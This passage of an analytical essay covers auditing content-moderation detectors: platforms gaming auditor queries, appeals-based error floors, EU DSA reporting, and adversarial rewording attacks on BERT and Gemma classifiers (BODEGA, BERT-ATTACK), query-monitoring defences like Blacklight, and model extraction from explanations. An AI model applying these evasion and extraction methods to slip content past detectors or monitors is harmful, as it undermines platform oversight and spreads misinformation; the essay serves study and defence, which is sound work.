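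Some of the most useful evidence lies outside the model. Casper and colleagues list training data, documentation, internal test results and deployment details. An auditor who saw that a detector's training labels came from ISOT would know, before querying the detector, that the labels depended on the publisher. Operating records also include the threshold, the rule for demoting posts before review, and the log of decisions and appeals, none of which are in the model's weights.

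| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | That particular inputs produce wrong or inconsistent verdicts | Whether untested inputs do too; whether real users get the same answers |
| Weights | More failures, found faster; some of the information that the network carries | Whether the search missed anything; how the platform uses the scores |
| Training data and documents | How the labels arose; what the developers tested and knew | What the trained model learned from the data |
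| Operating records | What happened to real posts, and which decisions the platform reversed | Mistakes that nobody reported or appealed |

Platforms object that wider access could leak trade secrets, and a stolen detector would be easier to evade. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need their own copy of the model. They could analyze it remotely on the platform's servers, or work on site under confidentiality agreements, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. This addresses much of the concern about theft, but the remote systems would need careful design because someone who can request enough of the model's internal values may be able to reconstruct its weights.

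### Why a platform can pass a test it recognises

The results of a query audit are faithful to how the system would behave in practice only if the platform treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes this faithfulness as guaranteed, but Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

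The trick needs no sophistication. Let *f* be the detector that the platform uses on real posts, *g* a cleaned-up version, and *A* the set of posts that the platform recognises as coming from the auditor:

answer(*x*) = *g*(*x*) if *x* is in *A*, and *f*(*x*) otherwise

If a platform moderates real posts with one detector, *f*, but answers the auditor with another, *g*, analysing those answers can't reveal anything about *f*. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An auditor can make the test posts indistinguishable from ordinary ones, or compare the answers with the log of decisions on real posts, which only helps if the platform can't edit the log first.

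A platform can also mislead people without changing its verdicts, by lying about the reasons for them. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but tells them it was their shoes. Someone who is told this once, and is wearing the wrong shoes, cannot prove that the bouncer is lying.

Their proof divides the input *x* into features that the provider is happy to mention, *x*ₗ, and features that it wants to hide, *x*_d. The real classifier *C* uses both and gives the verdict *y*. The provider then looks for a second classifier, *C*′, that uses only the presentable features and happens to agree in this one case:

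*C*′(*x*ₗ) = *y*

The provider sends the user the real verdict *y* with an explanation of *C*′. There is always a suitable *C*′, meaning one that returns *y* for this input. For example, the provider can use a classifier that returns *y* for this input and the opposite verdict for every other. Half of all possible classifiers on the presentable features would work, because each can be paired with one that gives the opposite verdict on every input, and exactly one of the two returns *y* for this input.

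Suppose a platform's detector, unlike the one in the hospital case, also took the size of a publisher's audience as an input and penalised publishers with small audiences. The platform could tell the editor that it demoted her story because the headline had an alarmed tone. The headline did have that tone and the story was demoted, so nothing she can see contradicts the explanation.

Comparing two cases can reveal an incomplete explanation that a single case can't. Suppose a platform removes a story and cites its headline, but leaves up the same story under the same headline in a national daily. The headline can't be the whole reason for the removal. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs with the same presentable features but different verdicts an incoherent pair. A classifier that used only the presentable features would give both inputs the same verdict, so one such pair proves that the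 classifier also used something else. They also show that if hidden features ever affect the verdict, at least one such pair must exist.

An auditor may need many attempts to find a case where changing sensitive details changes the verdict. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers to classify each as a good or bad credit risk, then swapped sensitive details between real profiles. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status together changed 4.25% of verdicts, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

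If each pair has a chance *q* of exposing the hidden features, an auditor who wants a 99% chance of success needs *n* pairs such that (1 − *q*)^*n* ≤ 0.01. That comes to 107 pairs for all four details together and 1,704 for sex and marital status. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555 for 99% confidence, but those figures correspond to 99.9%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion, since few users could submit even a hundred matched applications, and a provider can block anyone who sends too many.

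These networks made little use of the hidden details, which is why the pairs were rare. If swapping a small newspaper for a large one changed half of a detector's verdicts, an auditor who tested seven pairs would have a 99% chance of catching it. Anyone who can submit pairs can therefore detect crude discrimination easily. Subtle discrimination is much harder to detect and still affects many people, since a 0.27% effect would change 2,700 verdicts in every million. Finding no pair with different verdicts doesn't show that the detector is fair, and none of these tests work if the platform also falsifies the verdicts it gives the auditor.

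### A floor under the number of wrongful removals

An auditor with the platform's records can avoid some of these difficulties. When a user appeals and the platform restores the post, the platform in effect admits a mistake. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) work out what the number of such admissions implies. All three work at Meta, and the paper is purely theoretical and uses no data.

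Let *D* be the number of automated removals in some batch, *F* the number that were wrong, and *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal. Nobody knows *F*, but if every reversal corrected a real mistake, then

*R* ≤ *F*

People who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts the platform removes, so the share of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. The floor doesn't depend on appellants being typical. If few people appeal, *R* will be far below *F*, but it won't exceed *F*. The auditor can check the floor at any time, since later reversals can only raise it.

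Suppose a platform declares an error budget of 3%, meaning that at most 3% of its removals should be wrong. It makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform has missed its target.

The platform might reply that some of the reversals were themselves mistakes, or goodwill gestures. Let *ε* be the share of reversals that didn't correct a real error. The target is still missed as long as

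(1 − *ε*) × 47,000 > 30,000

which is true for any *ε* below about 36.2%. To rescue its claim, the platform would have to argue that it was wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The platform must count each reversal only once, and only if the removal was among the million in the batch. If it compared this month's reversals with this month's removals, reversals of older decisions would inflate the total. The second reviewer must have seen the same evidence and applied the same policy just as strictly, since a reviewer who restores posts whenever in doubt will also restore some that deserved removal. The platform must also have set the 3% target for this batch in advance. An auditor can check most of this by inspecting records, without guessing why some people appeal and others don't.

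"Wrong" here means contrary to the platform's own policy. If the policy is bad, or the detector and the reviewers misapply it in the same way, the count will not include the resulting errors.

Agarwal and colleagues apply similar reasoning to recall. Suppose that users' reports lead the platform to remove 140,000 posts that it had wrongly left up. Even if all the million automated removals were correct, recall could not exceed 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. This ceiling is valid only if the million includes every removal of violating content in the area under study. A company that runs several removal systems could easily leave some out, which would make the ceiling too low.

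Passing the appeals check doesn't prove that wrongful removals are within the budget. If reviewers granted 20,000 appeals instead of 47,000, the figure would fall to 2%, within the budget, even though the number of wrongful removals hadn't changed. A platform also can't fail the check if users can appeal no more than 3% of removals, however bad its detector is. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such cases as uninformative rather than clean.

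Comparing the records with a random sample of removals can reveal a fault in the sample or the records, but not bad moderation. Suppose experts review the sample and conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that no more than *U* removals in the whole batch were wrong. An auditor could then raise an alarm if *R* is greater than *U*. But *R* can't exceed *F*, so an alarm requires *F* to exceed *U* too, which would mean the experts' limit was wrong. The limit is calculated so that this happens at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the moderation is. If moderation gets worse, a sound sample will produce a higher *U*, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence of good moderation.

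The appeals check also misses cases like the hospital story. The same arithmetic could apply to demotions, but the newspaper can't appeal a demotion it doesn't know about, so the mistake would never be counted in *R*.

### What EU law requires

The most developed legal requirements for such evidence are in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 15 requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Under Article 42, very large platforms (more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. A standard template, in use since July 2025, asks for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", and for the method behind the figures. That wording excludes posts that a platform only demotes.

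Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and an explanation of how a platform's algorithms work, and approved researchers can apply for internal data to study risks to society. Article 40(12) separately covers data that is already public. Companies that breach the DSA can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to *Karten auf den Tisch*, an overview from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG.

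Researchers have had trouble using these rights. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the interfaces through which the two companies supply public data, including the data's quality and completeness, and describes where access falls short. Even with complete public data, a researcher could see the hospital story but not the score the detector gave it.

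The DSA also doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues identify three readings the text allows. A platform could have experts review a random sample of its removals, which is expensive but gives an independent estimate of precision. It could instead report the share of decisions that users didn't succeed in overturning, which costs almost nothing because the records already exist. Or it could give only a written description, which nobody can test.

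Calculating accuracy from appeals rewards the wrong behaviour, since a platform can improve its measured accuracy by rejecting more appeals. It also makes the appeals check circular, because the platform's claim and the evidence against it would come from the same records. Current law also limits the check, because it requires platforms to report past results but not to declare a target in advance. Without a declared error budget, auditors have no limit against which to compare 47,000 reversals. Agarwal and colleagues propose making platforms publish an error budget. They admit that a company would be tempted to choose a target too lax to miss, and suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally.

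### What platforms and auditors have published

The official audits have been fairly favourable. The second round, for 2024/2025, covered 23 very large platforms and search engines, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG (2026) counted 79% of the auditors' opinions as positive, 15% as positive with comments and 6% as negative, an improvement on 72%, 17% and 11% the year before. KPMG carries out DSA audits itself, so it isn't neutral. More importantly, the opinions cover whether platforms meet their legal duties, and a platform can meet the duty to publish an accuracy figure even if the figure is poor.

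Demands for verification rest on the idea that transparency reports can guide public policy only if there is a reliable way to check what platforms say in them (Zornetta, 2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the standard template, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows the platforms' own figures for all kinds of moderation combined. YouTube's figures exclude advertisements, which it reported separately.

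The last column doesn't come from the platforms. If accuracy *a*, precision *p* and recall *r* all describe the same set of items, they determine what share of those items broke the rules:

share = (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
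| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145%, which is impossible |

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. Averaging over countries or over several systems may explain this, and could distort the other rows too. Taken at face value, the figures imply that Facebook measured its systems on content that almost never broke the rules, while TikTok measured its own on content that nearly always did. Nobody can use these figures to tell which company has the better detector.

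YouTube reported that its automated systems had almost 99% accuracy but a recall of 0.0015, which would mean that they caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. Either the systems miss nearly all violations or YouTube counted violations in an unusual way.

Platforms' other records often disagree with their reports. The DSA obliges platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues compared this database with the reports for decisions platforms made on their own initiative under their terms of service. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions on user content, but only 0.17 million appeared in the database. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. An auditor who wanted to apply the appeals check to automated removals would struggle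 even to count them.

Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, found similar problems at Instagram before the standard template came in. In its first DSA report, Instagram counted 76.3 million removals, but 71.4 million of them did not appear under any named rule. Much of this gap may have been spam, which Instagram listed separately from the second report onwards. By the fourth report the gap had shrunk to about 150,000. The third report listed 18 million account terminations, while the public database listed 12.6 million. Some figures also combined Instagram with Facebook, and Meta acknowledges in its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) that it could not always separate the data.

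Sekwenz and colleagues treat such gaps as a financial auditor would, as possible signs of faulty reporting that deserve investigation. A gap doesn't show that any particular removal was wrong, and consistent reports could still describe a bad detector.

Auditors have even less to check for misinformation. In its assessment of risks to society, Instagram included disinformation and listed classifiers for deceptive content, partnerships with fact-checkers and demotion among its remedies. Sekwenz and colleagues looked for matching enforcement figures in Instagram's reports, but the nearest categories were fraud and deception, spam, and restricted goods. They found no category for election interference. Meta also described demoting "borderline content" that might spread disinformation without breaking its rules, but the researchers could not trace these demotions in the enforcement figures or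 the public database. The newer template requires accuracy figures by language, but platforms can meet that requirement without giving a separate error rate for misinformation.

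## How manipulation exploits opacity, and whether secrecy protects

An auditor with query access looks for a detector's mistakes by submitting altered versions of a post. Someone who wants to spread a false story can do the same and publish whichever version gets through. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a hypothetical foreign actor who tries to cause panic with a false report that radioactive dust is approaching after a fire at a Ukrainian power plant. If the platform blocks the report, the actor might replace "approaching" with "coming" and try again. If the change alters the detector's verdict but preserves the meaning, the new text is called an adversarial example.

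Platforms cite the threat of manipulation as a reason for saying little about how their detectors work. Whether this secrecy protects the detectors depends on how much evaders can find out for themselves.

### One word, another verdict

Rewording can get a false story past a detector because the score can depend on shortcuts such as emotional tone, which misled the trained detectors in Wan and colleagues' experiments. An author can remove that tone without changing the false claim.

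In one test by Przybyła and colleagues, a small recurrent network gave a propaganda score of 0.95 to a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and praised the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. An automated attack tried 26 versions and settled on replacing "Despite" with "Given", which lowered the score to 0.45, just below the threshold of 0.5. The researchers regard this as a small change in meaning. It alters the logic of the sentence but keeps the loaded phrase about hysteria, which is presumably what made the sentence propaganda.

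The attacker never learned why "Despite" counted for so much and didn't need to, but the operator needs to know because she has to repair the fault, not just block this one sentence.

The search is harder when the attacker can see less. Access to the model's weights makes it faster, as it does for an auditor. For someone who can only query the detector, a numerical score helps much more than a verdict alone. The score shows whether each change has brought the text closer to passing (Bethany and Chiang, 2025, *CAMOUFLAGE*). On a platform that demotes posts without notice, users don't even learn the verdict and have to guess it from the number of views.

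### What the BODEGA benchmark measured

Earlier studies of such attacks used different data, detectors and methods, so nobody could compare their results. Przybyła and colleagues built a common test, BODEGA, which runs eight published attack methods against four detectors on four tasks. The tasks are recognising articles from strongly partisan publishers, spotting sentences that use propaganda techniques, checking claims against Wikipedia passages, and identifying Twitter threads that began with a rumour. Each task has about 400 texts to attack. Six of the attack methods work on words, one changes single characters, and one paraphrases whole sentences. The detectors are BiLSTM (the small recurrent network), BERT, and two versions of Google's Gemma language model, with 2 and 7 billion weights.

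The attackers in BODEGA know the detector's general design and training data, see its numerical scores, and can send unlimited queries, although the benchmark records how many they send. Przybyła and colleagues concede that real platforms reveal almost nothing of this kind. The results therefore show how fragile the detectors are, but not how often evasion succeeds on a real platform.

An attack that changes the verdict by ruining the text is useless to the attacker. The score for each altered text is therefore a product:

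BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity is a separate trained model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the new text keeps the old meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. An attack method's overall score is the average over all the texts.

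The method BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with others that suit the context, changed 98% of BiLSTM's verdicts on partisan news. In those cases semantic similarity averaged 0.66 and character similarity 0.99:

0.98 × 0.66 × 0.99 = 0.64

It needed about 488 queries per article. Multiplying the averages is a shortcut, but it gives the published score here. The paraphrasing method changed 94% of the same detector's verdicts, but its score rounds to 0.00 because semantic similarity was 0.08 and character similarity was 0.02.

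A model's rating of meaning can be wrong, so the researchers also read 80 of the highest-scoring attacks on BiLSTM, 20 from each task. They judged that 14 had changed the meaning too much, 8 of them in rumour threads. One of the 14 made a true claim about the date of a film false by changing "1986" to "1987". BODEGA counts the changed verdict as a successful attack, although the new verdict may well be correct. Since these were the best-scoring attacks, the proportion that changed the meaning too much is probably higher among the rest.

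### Larger models are not reliably safer

Przybyła and colleagues also ran the attacks only on non-credible texts that the detector had correctly flagged, the situation a real evader faces. The table gives the best score of any attack method, with the average number of queries in brackets. Higher scores mean a weaker detector.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
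| Partisan news | 0.61 (565) | 0.57 (754) | 0.57 (762) | 0.31 (2,313) |
| Propaganda | 0.66 (50) | 0.50 (100) | 0.55 (94) | 0.53 (110) |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 (123) | 0.41 (207) | 0.50 (254) | 0.52 (174) |
| Rumours | 0.62 (154) | 0.39 (174) | 0.41 (1,108) | 0.44 (202) |

BERT was the most resistant to attack on three of the four tasks, although both Gemma models are far larger. On fact-checking, the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. Gemma 7B had an F1 of 0.97 on that task, but BERT-ATTACK still changed Gemma 7B's verdict on 80% of the false claims the model had caught. Some of the attack's edits will have altered the meaning of the claim itself.

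The researchers conclude that newer and more accurate models are no less vulnerable, and that smaller ones may suit this work better. Their results don't fully support the advice to prefer smaller models. Several gaps between BERT and the Gemma models are only 0.02 to 0.05, on subsets of about 400 texts. When the attacks covered all the texts, Gemma 7B was the hardest to fool on propaganda as well as partisan news. It also resisted misspellings best on every task. On fact-checking, the character-changing method got 64% of false claims past BiLSTM, 27% past BERT and 3% past Gemma 7B. An evader would use word swaps instead, but size evidently does protect against some attacks. Both Gemma models date from 2024 and are small compared with current systems, so the comparison can't show how current systems would fare.

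Detectors that look up evidence can also be fooled. Bethany and Chiang misled four of them in 47% of attempts on average, compared with at most 27% for older methods. Their attack used about ten queries per claim and had no access to the detectors' scores. Simplifying the text before the detector scored it cut the attack's success by up to 65%. This defence resembles the paraphrasing that Wan and colleagues tried against shortcuts, and it has the same drawback of adding a second opaque model.

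Another defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered texts with the correct labels to the training data. Przybyła and colleagues say this can limit the number of successful attacks, but they do not claim it prevents them. They also recommend using detectors to decide what human reviewers look at next, because many altered texts look odd to a person. A reviewer would be unlikely to approve a false alarm about radioactive dust just because it says "coming".

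### Making true stories look false

An attacker can also cause a detector to give an accurate story a high fake-news score, so that the platform suppresses it. The attacker usually can't edit the story, but many detectors also use replies, user reports, sharing patterns or retrieved documents, all of which outsiders can influence.

The rumour task in BODEGA includes the replies to each post, and Przybyła and colleagues note that an attacker can add replies from anonymous accounts. They cite earlier research in which adding a comment beneath an article changed a detector's verdict on it. Their fact-checking task uses passages from Wikipedia, where vandals alter articles and hoaxers create new ones.

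Suppose the detector in the hospital case also treated comments expressing disbelief as a warning sign, a signal Meta says it uses. People who wanted the closure to go unnoticed could fill the thread with such comments and raise the score from 0.80 to 0.91. The newspaper would have done nothing wrong, and nothing in its own post would explain the higher score.

BODEGA doesn't report separately how often attacks caused credible texts to be flagged, but its results allow a rough inference for partisan news. BERT-ATTACK changed BERT's verdict, in either direction, on 96% of the 400 articles. About 200 of those articles came from publishers without a strong partisan bias. Even if all 16 or so failures were among these 200, the attack changed the verdict on at least 184 of them, or 92%. Some of these changes will have cleared articles that BERT had wrongly flagged, and the rest made acceptable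 articles look partisan. On rumour threads, the same attack changed 44% of BERT's verdicts overall but 69% of those on correctly flagged rumours, so the remaining threads must have been harder to flip.

These attacks altered the articles' own wording. An outsider can't do that to a newspaper's post, but the newspaper's editors change wording every day. One ordinary edit is far less likely to introduce a harmful word than a deliberate search of several hundred attempts, but a large platform handles many ordinary edits. A fragile detector can therefore demote an honest story because a sub-editor chose one synonym over another.

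### Why an attack looks like an ordinary mistake

On the hypothetical platform with a million posts, the detector missed 1,000 of the 10,000 false ones. Perhaps 100 of these came from people who had searched for wording that would pass, while the other 900 were written naturally and got through by luck. All 1,000 would look the same in the operator's log, each a false post with a low score. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, make the general point that a flag reflects the classifier's decision, not the truth. A successful evasion is by definition a false negative, a kind of error the detector also makes without any attack.

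An operator can check whether a post passed because of an irrelevant word, and look for other posts with the same word, only if the model is readable. Readability wouldn't reveal intent, though, since many honest writers begin a sentence with "Given". The best evidence of an attack is usually the series of rejected versions that came before, but even that can be ambiguous. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) note in *Blacklight* that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's settings can't tell a preparatory query from the finished attack.

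An ordinary error calls for better training data or a different threshold, whereas a deliberate search for ways to evade the detector may justify closing accounts. An operator who mistakes an error for an attack will punish people who only rewrote a headline.

If the operator suspects suppression, she can run the detector again without the replies. If the hospital story's score dropped from 0.91 to 0.80, the replies had raised it. She still couldn't tell from this test whether they came from an organised campaign or from residents who sincerely couldn't believe the news.

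### Raising the price of a search

Secrecy about a detector is a matter of degree, because an attacker with unlimited queries would eventually learn every verdict. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) place an attacker with a few queries and one who knows the whole model at opposite ends of a scale. They ask how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half the damage that full knowledge would allow. For a classifier that gives each new item the label of the most similar training example, they proved that this number grows in proportion to the size of the training set. A verdict on one item reveals little about very different items, so the attacker has to test items of every kind.

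The proof covers only an artificial task in two dimensions, and Głuch and Urbanke suspect that neural networks may be far less secure. A detector that relies on tone is easier to attack, since a rewording that works on one post may work on thousands.

Platforms can make each query expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's cost as

cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged

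*Q*_total is the number of queries, *Q*_flagged the number the classifier flags, *c*₀ the basic cost of any query and *c*_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. The basic cost is low on a social network. Facebook, for example, has let users upload 1,000 images at once. A flagged query can cost much more if the platform slows down or suspends the account in response.

An evader who edits a flagged article until a version passes will usually have collected a flag for most earlier versions. If a platform suspended accounts after ten flags, a search of 565 attempts, the BODEGA average for partisan news on BiLSTM, could use up more than 50 accounts. Attackers can reduce these losses by planning the search to trigger fewer flags, as Debenedetti and colleagues showed with images. Suspensions would also affect honest users, because most of the posts that the hypothetical detector flags are true.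 A platform would therefore need human review before it could fairly suspend anyone.

Monitoring can detect attackers as they search for an input that fools the detector, because they try many near-identical inputs. Li and colleagues built a system, Blacklight, that gives each input a compact fingerprint and raises an alarm when a new fingerprint closely matches an old one. In their tests, four of the five kinds of attack typically triggered the alarm within two to six queries, although these attacks often need thousands to succeed. The fifth took fewer than 40 on average. When the system rejected the matched queries, no attacks succeeded. Blacklight compares inputs across all accounts, so attackers can't evade it by opening new ones.

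Li and colleagues tested only images and left text for later work. Their method assumes that honest users rarely submit near-identical inputs, which is doubtful for news. Hundreds of outlets publish the same agency report with small changes, and readers repost it with their own headlines. A text monitor would have to distinguish this normal copying from an attacker's drafts, perhaps by also considering timing and account history. Query limits also help less against newer attacks that need only about ten queries.

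### What explanations give away

Explanations could undermine these defences by telling an attacker more per query. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations that consist of a gradient, a list showing how much the output would change if each input number rose slightly. The simplest case is a linear model with weights *w* and input *x*:

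*f*(*x*) = *w·x*, so the gradient of *f* is *w*

For a word-weight detector like the ones in Verma's audit, a single full gradient reveals the whole model, which could mean as many as 50,000 weights. A notice that named the three most influential words in a post would reveal something about only three of those weights.

Milli and colleagues extended the result to a small neural network with *d* input numbers and *h* hidden units:

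*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ max(*A*ᵢ*·x*, 0)

Each unit is off when *A*ᵢ·*x* is negative and on otherwise. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches. When exactly one unit switches, the gradient changes by plus or minus that unit's weights, *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ. An attacker can therefore find the switching points one by one, read off each unit's weights from the change, and work out the signs at the end. This takes on the order of *h* log *h* queries, compared with at least the order of *dh* for someone who sees only the outputs. With *d* = 1,000 inputs and *h* = 100 units, and ignoring constant factors, that is hundreds of queries instead of 100,000.

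The theorem requires exact gradients, inputs that the attacker can choose freely, and a network with one hidden layer whose units have linearly independent weights. A transformer that reads words doesn't neatly meet any of these conditions. But Milli and colleagues also copied larger image models with a cruder method. A copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, whereas copying from labels alone took 1,000 queries.

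Later research has confirmed the danger for some models but has not shown it for fake-news detectors. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. Counterfactual explanations, which state how the output would change if features of the input changed, have allowed exact copies of decision trees and simple linear models under favourable assumptions. In another study, a copy trained with about 1,000 counterfactuals agreed with the original roughly 93% of the time on census-style data. None of the 13 studies used text, and attributions for single pixels gave an attacker little help with images. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no family of explanations is uniformly unsafe.

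An attacker with a copy of a detector could use it to find a version of a post that evades detection, without the platform limiting or monitoring the queries, and then post that version. *Cutpurse* (2026), a paper on copying models of tabular data, cites a finding that feature-importance explanations reduce the number of queries needed for evasion. Oksuz and colleagues point out that withholding explanations doesn't remove the risk, because attackers can derive some explanations from ordinary outputs. An attacker who has the training data can build a substitute without querying the platform.

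These results are a good reason not to offer an unlimited service that returns exact gradients for any text, but they are weak evidence against sending an author a short written reason for a decision about a post she published.

### The case for secrecy

The argument against giving reasons rests on three claims:

1. Reasons tell evaders what to change.
2. Evaders could not find this out in any other way.
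3. The extra evasion would do more harm than secrecy does to people whose posts the platform wrongly restricts.

How much a disclosed reason helps someone evade a detector depends on what the detector judges. If the platform told the newspaper's editor that the alarmed tone of her headline had raised the score, anyone spreading a false story could learn to write calmly. If it told her that the detector had found no announcement by the health authority, a liar would have to forge one or drop the claim, while the editor could send the real one. Disclosure is therefore most dangerous for detectors that judge style, which are also the most likely to flag her by mistake. It is less risky for evidence-based detectors, although naming their sources could show a manipulator which pages to tamper with.

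The attackers in BODEGA fooled detectors without receiving any reasons, which contradicts the claim that evaders depend on them. They did have scores and unlimited queries, so a platform can make evasion harder by withholding scores and limiting testing, and it can do both while still giving reasons. Telling evaders that a post was demoted may help them more than anything else the platform discloses, because otherwise they have to guess from view counts. Even without being told, an organised group with many accounts can compare the reach of different versions, whereas the newspaper has only one story and one account. Secrecy therefore slows the group somewhat, but it may leave the newspaper with no way to learn what happened.

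The comparison of harms needs numbers that platforms don't publish. Milli and colleagues include gaming among the valid reasons for keeping a model secret, but they don't weigh it against the harm to people whom a model misjudges. On the hypothetical platform, the detector flagged 9,000 false posts and 19,800 true ones. Let *c* be the share of those true posts that the platform would restore because their authors received reasons, and *e* the share of those false posts that would escape because evaders learned from them. If a false post that escapes does *k* times as much harm as a true post that stays suppressed, giving reasons does more good than harm when

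19,800 × *c* > 9,000 × *e* × *k*

If giving reasons restored 10% of the flagged true posts, or 1,980, and the harms were equal, disclosure would be worthwhile unless it let more than 22% of the flagged false posts escape detection. If each false post did ten times as much harm, the limit would be 2.2%. A false cure in an epidemic might justify a *k* above ten, and a trivial rumour about a celebrity a much lower one, so a platform could reasonably withhold details for some subjects and not for others.

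## Which explanations reflect what the model did

A neural detector outputs only a score, so a platform that wants to give the newspaper's editor a reason needs a separate procedure to produce one, and that procedure can be wrong. If the platform tells her that the detector flagged her article because of the headline's alarmed tone, the explanation may accurately describe how the score was calculated, or it may only sound plausible.

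Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. They imagine a judge who receives a defendant's risk score with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case, since the judge would rely on reasoning the model never used.

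An argument that a story is false may not explain the detector's score. If the health authority has announced no closure, that is a good reason to doubt the hospital story, but a detector that reads only the post cannot have used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg set two rules for testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The test shouldn't rely on people's judgment of the explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. It also shouldn't use correct labels, because an explanation can be faithful whether the verdict is right or wrong. Research on fake news often ignores both rules. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) uses a language model to grade the written explanations, then supports the grades by measuring whether the predicted verdicts match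 the true ones. That measure shows how often the detector was right, but not why it reached its verdicts. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025) claims that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, "instill certainty" that a detector's outputs are reliable, though neither method was designed to establish that.

### Explanations made by hiding words

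LIME and SHAP produce attributions, which give each word a share of the detector's score. Both hide parts of the text and record the detector's output, so they need only query access.

LIME makes many altered copies of a post, each with some words missing, and collects their scores. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of the words present, to imitate the detector *f* on these copies. It chooses the *g* that minimises

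Σ *π*(*x*′) × (*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′))² + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *x*′ is an altered copy, *π*(*x*′) gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original, and *Ω*(*g*) penalises complicated models. The weights in *g* are the explanation. Their sum is meant to approximate the detector's behaviour only for posts very similar to this one. Siwek and colleagues used about 1,000 altered copies per article and kept up to 20 words.

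SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose the platform splits the hospital post into its alarmed words ("shock", "fury" and the like) and everything else, and scores all four combinations:

| Text that the detector receives | Score |
|---|---:|
| The whole post | 0.91 |
| Everything except the alarmed words | 0.40 |
| The alarmed words alone | 0.86 |
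| Nothing | 0.30 |

The alarmed words raise the score by 0.56 if the platform adds them to an empty text, and by 0.51 if it adds them to the rest of the post. SHAP takes the average, 0.535. The remaining text adds 0.10 or 0.05, depending on the order, for an average of 0.075. The two shares add up to 0.61, the difference between the scores of the full post and the empty text. With twenty words instead of two groups, there would be over a million combinations, so the software tests only a sample. Siwek and colleagues allowed 100 combinations per article.

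A third method, Integrated Gradients, needs access to the model's weights. It changes the numbers that represent the words in small steps, from those of an empty text to those of the real one, and averages the gradient of the model's score along the way. The words whose numbers contributed most to the change in score get the largest shares of it.

### Two deletion tests

An attribution makes a claim that anyone with query access can test. If the cited words really produced the score, removing them should lower it, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into standard measures:

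comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the cited words)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(cited words alone)

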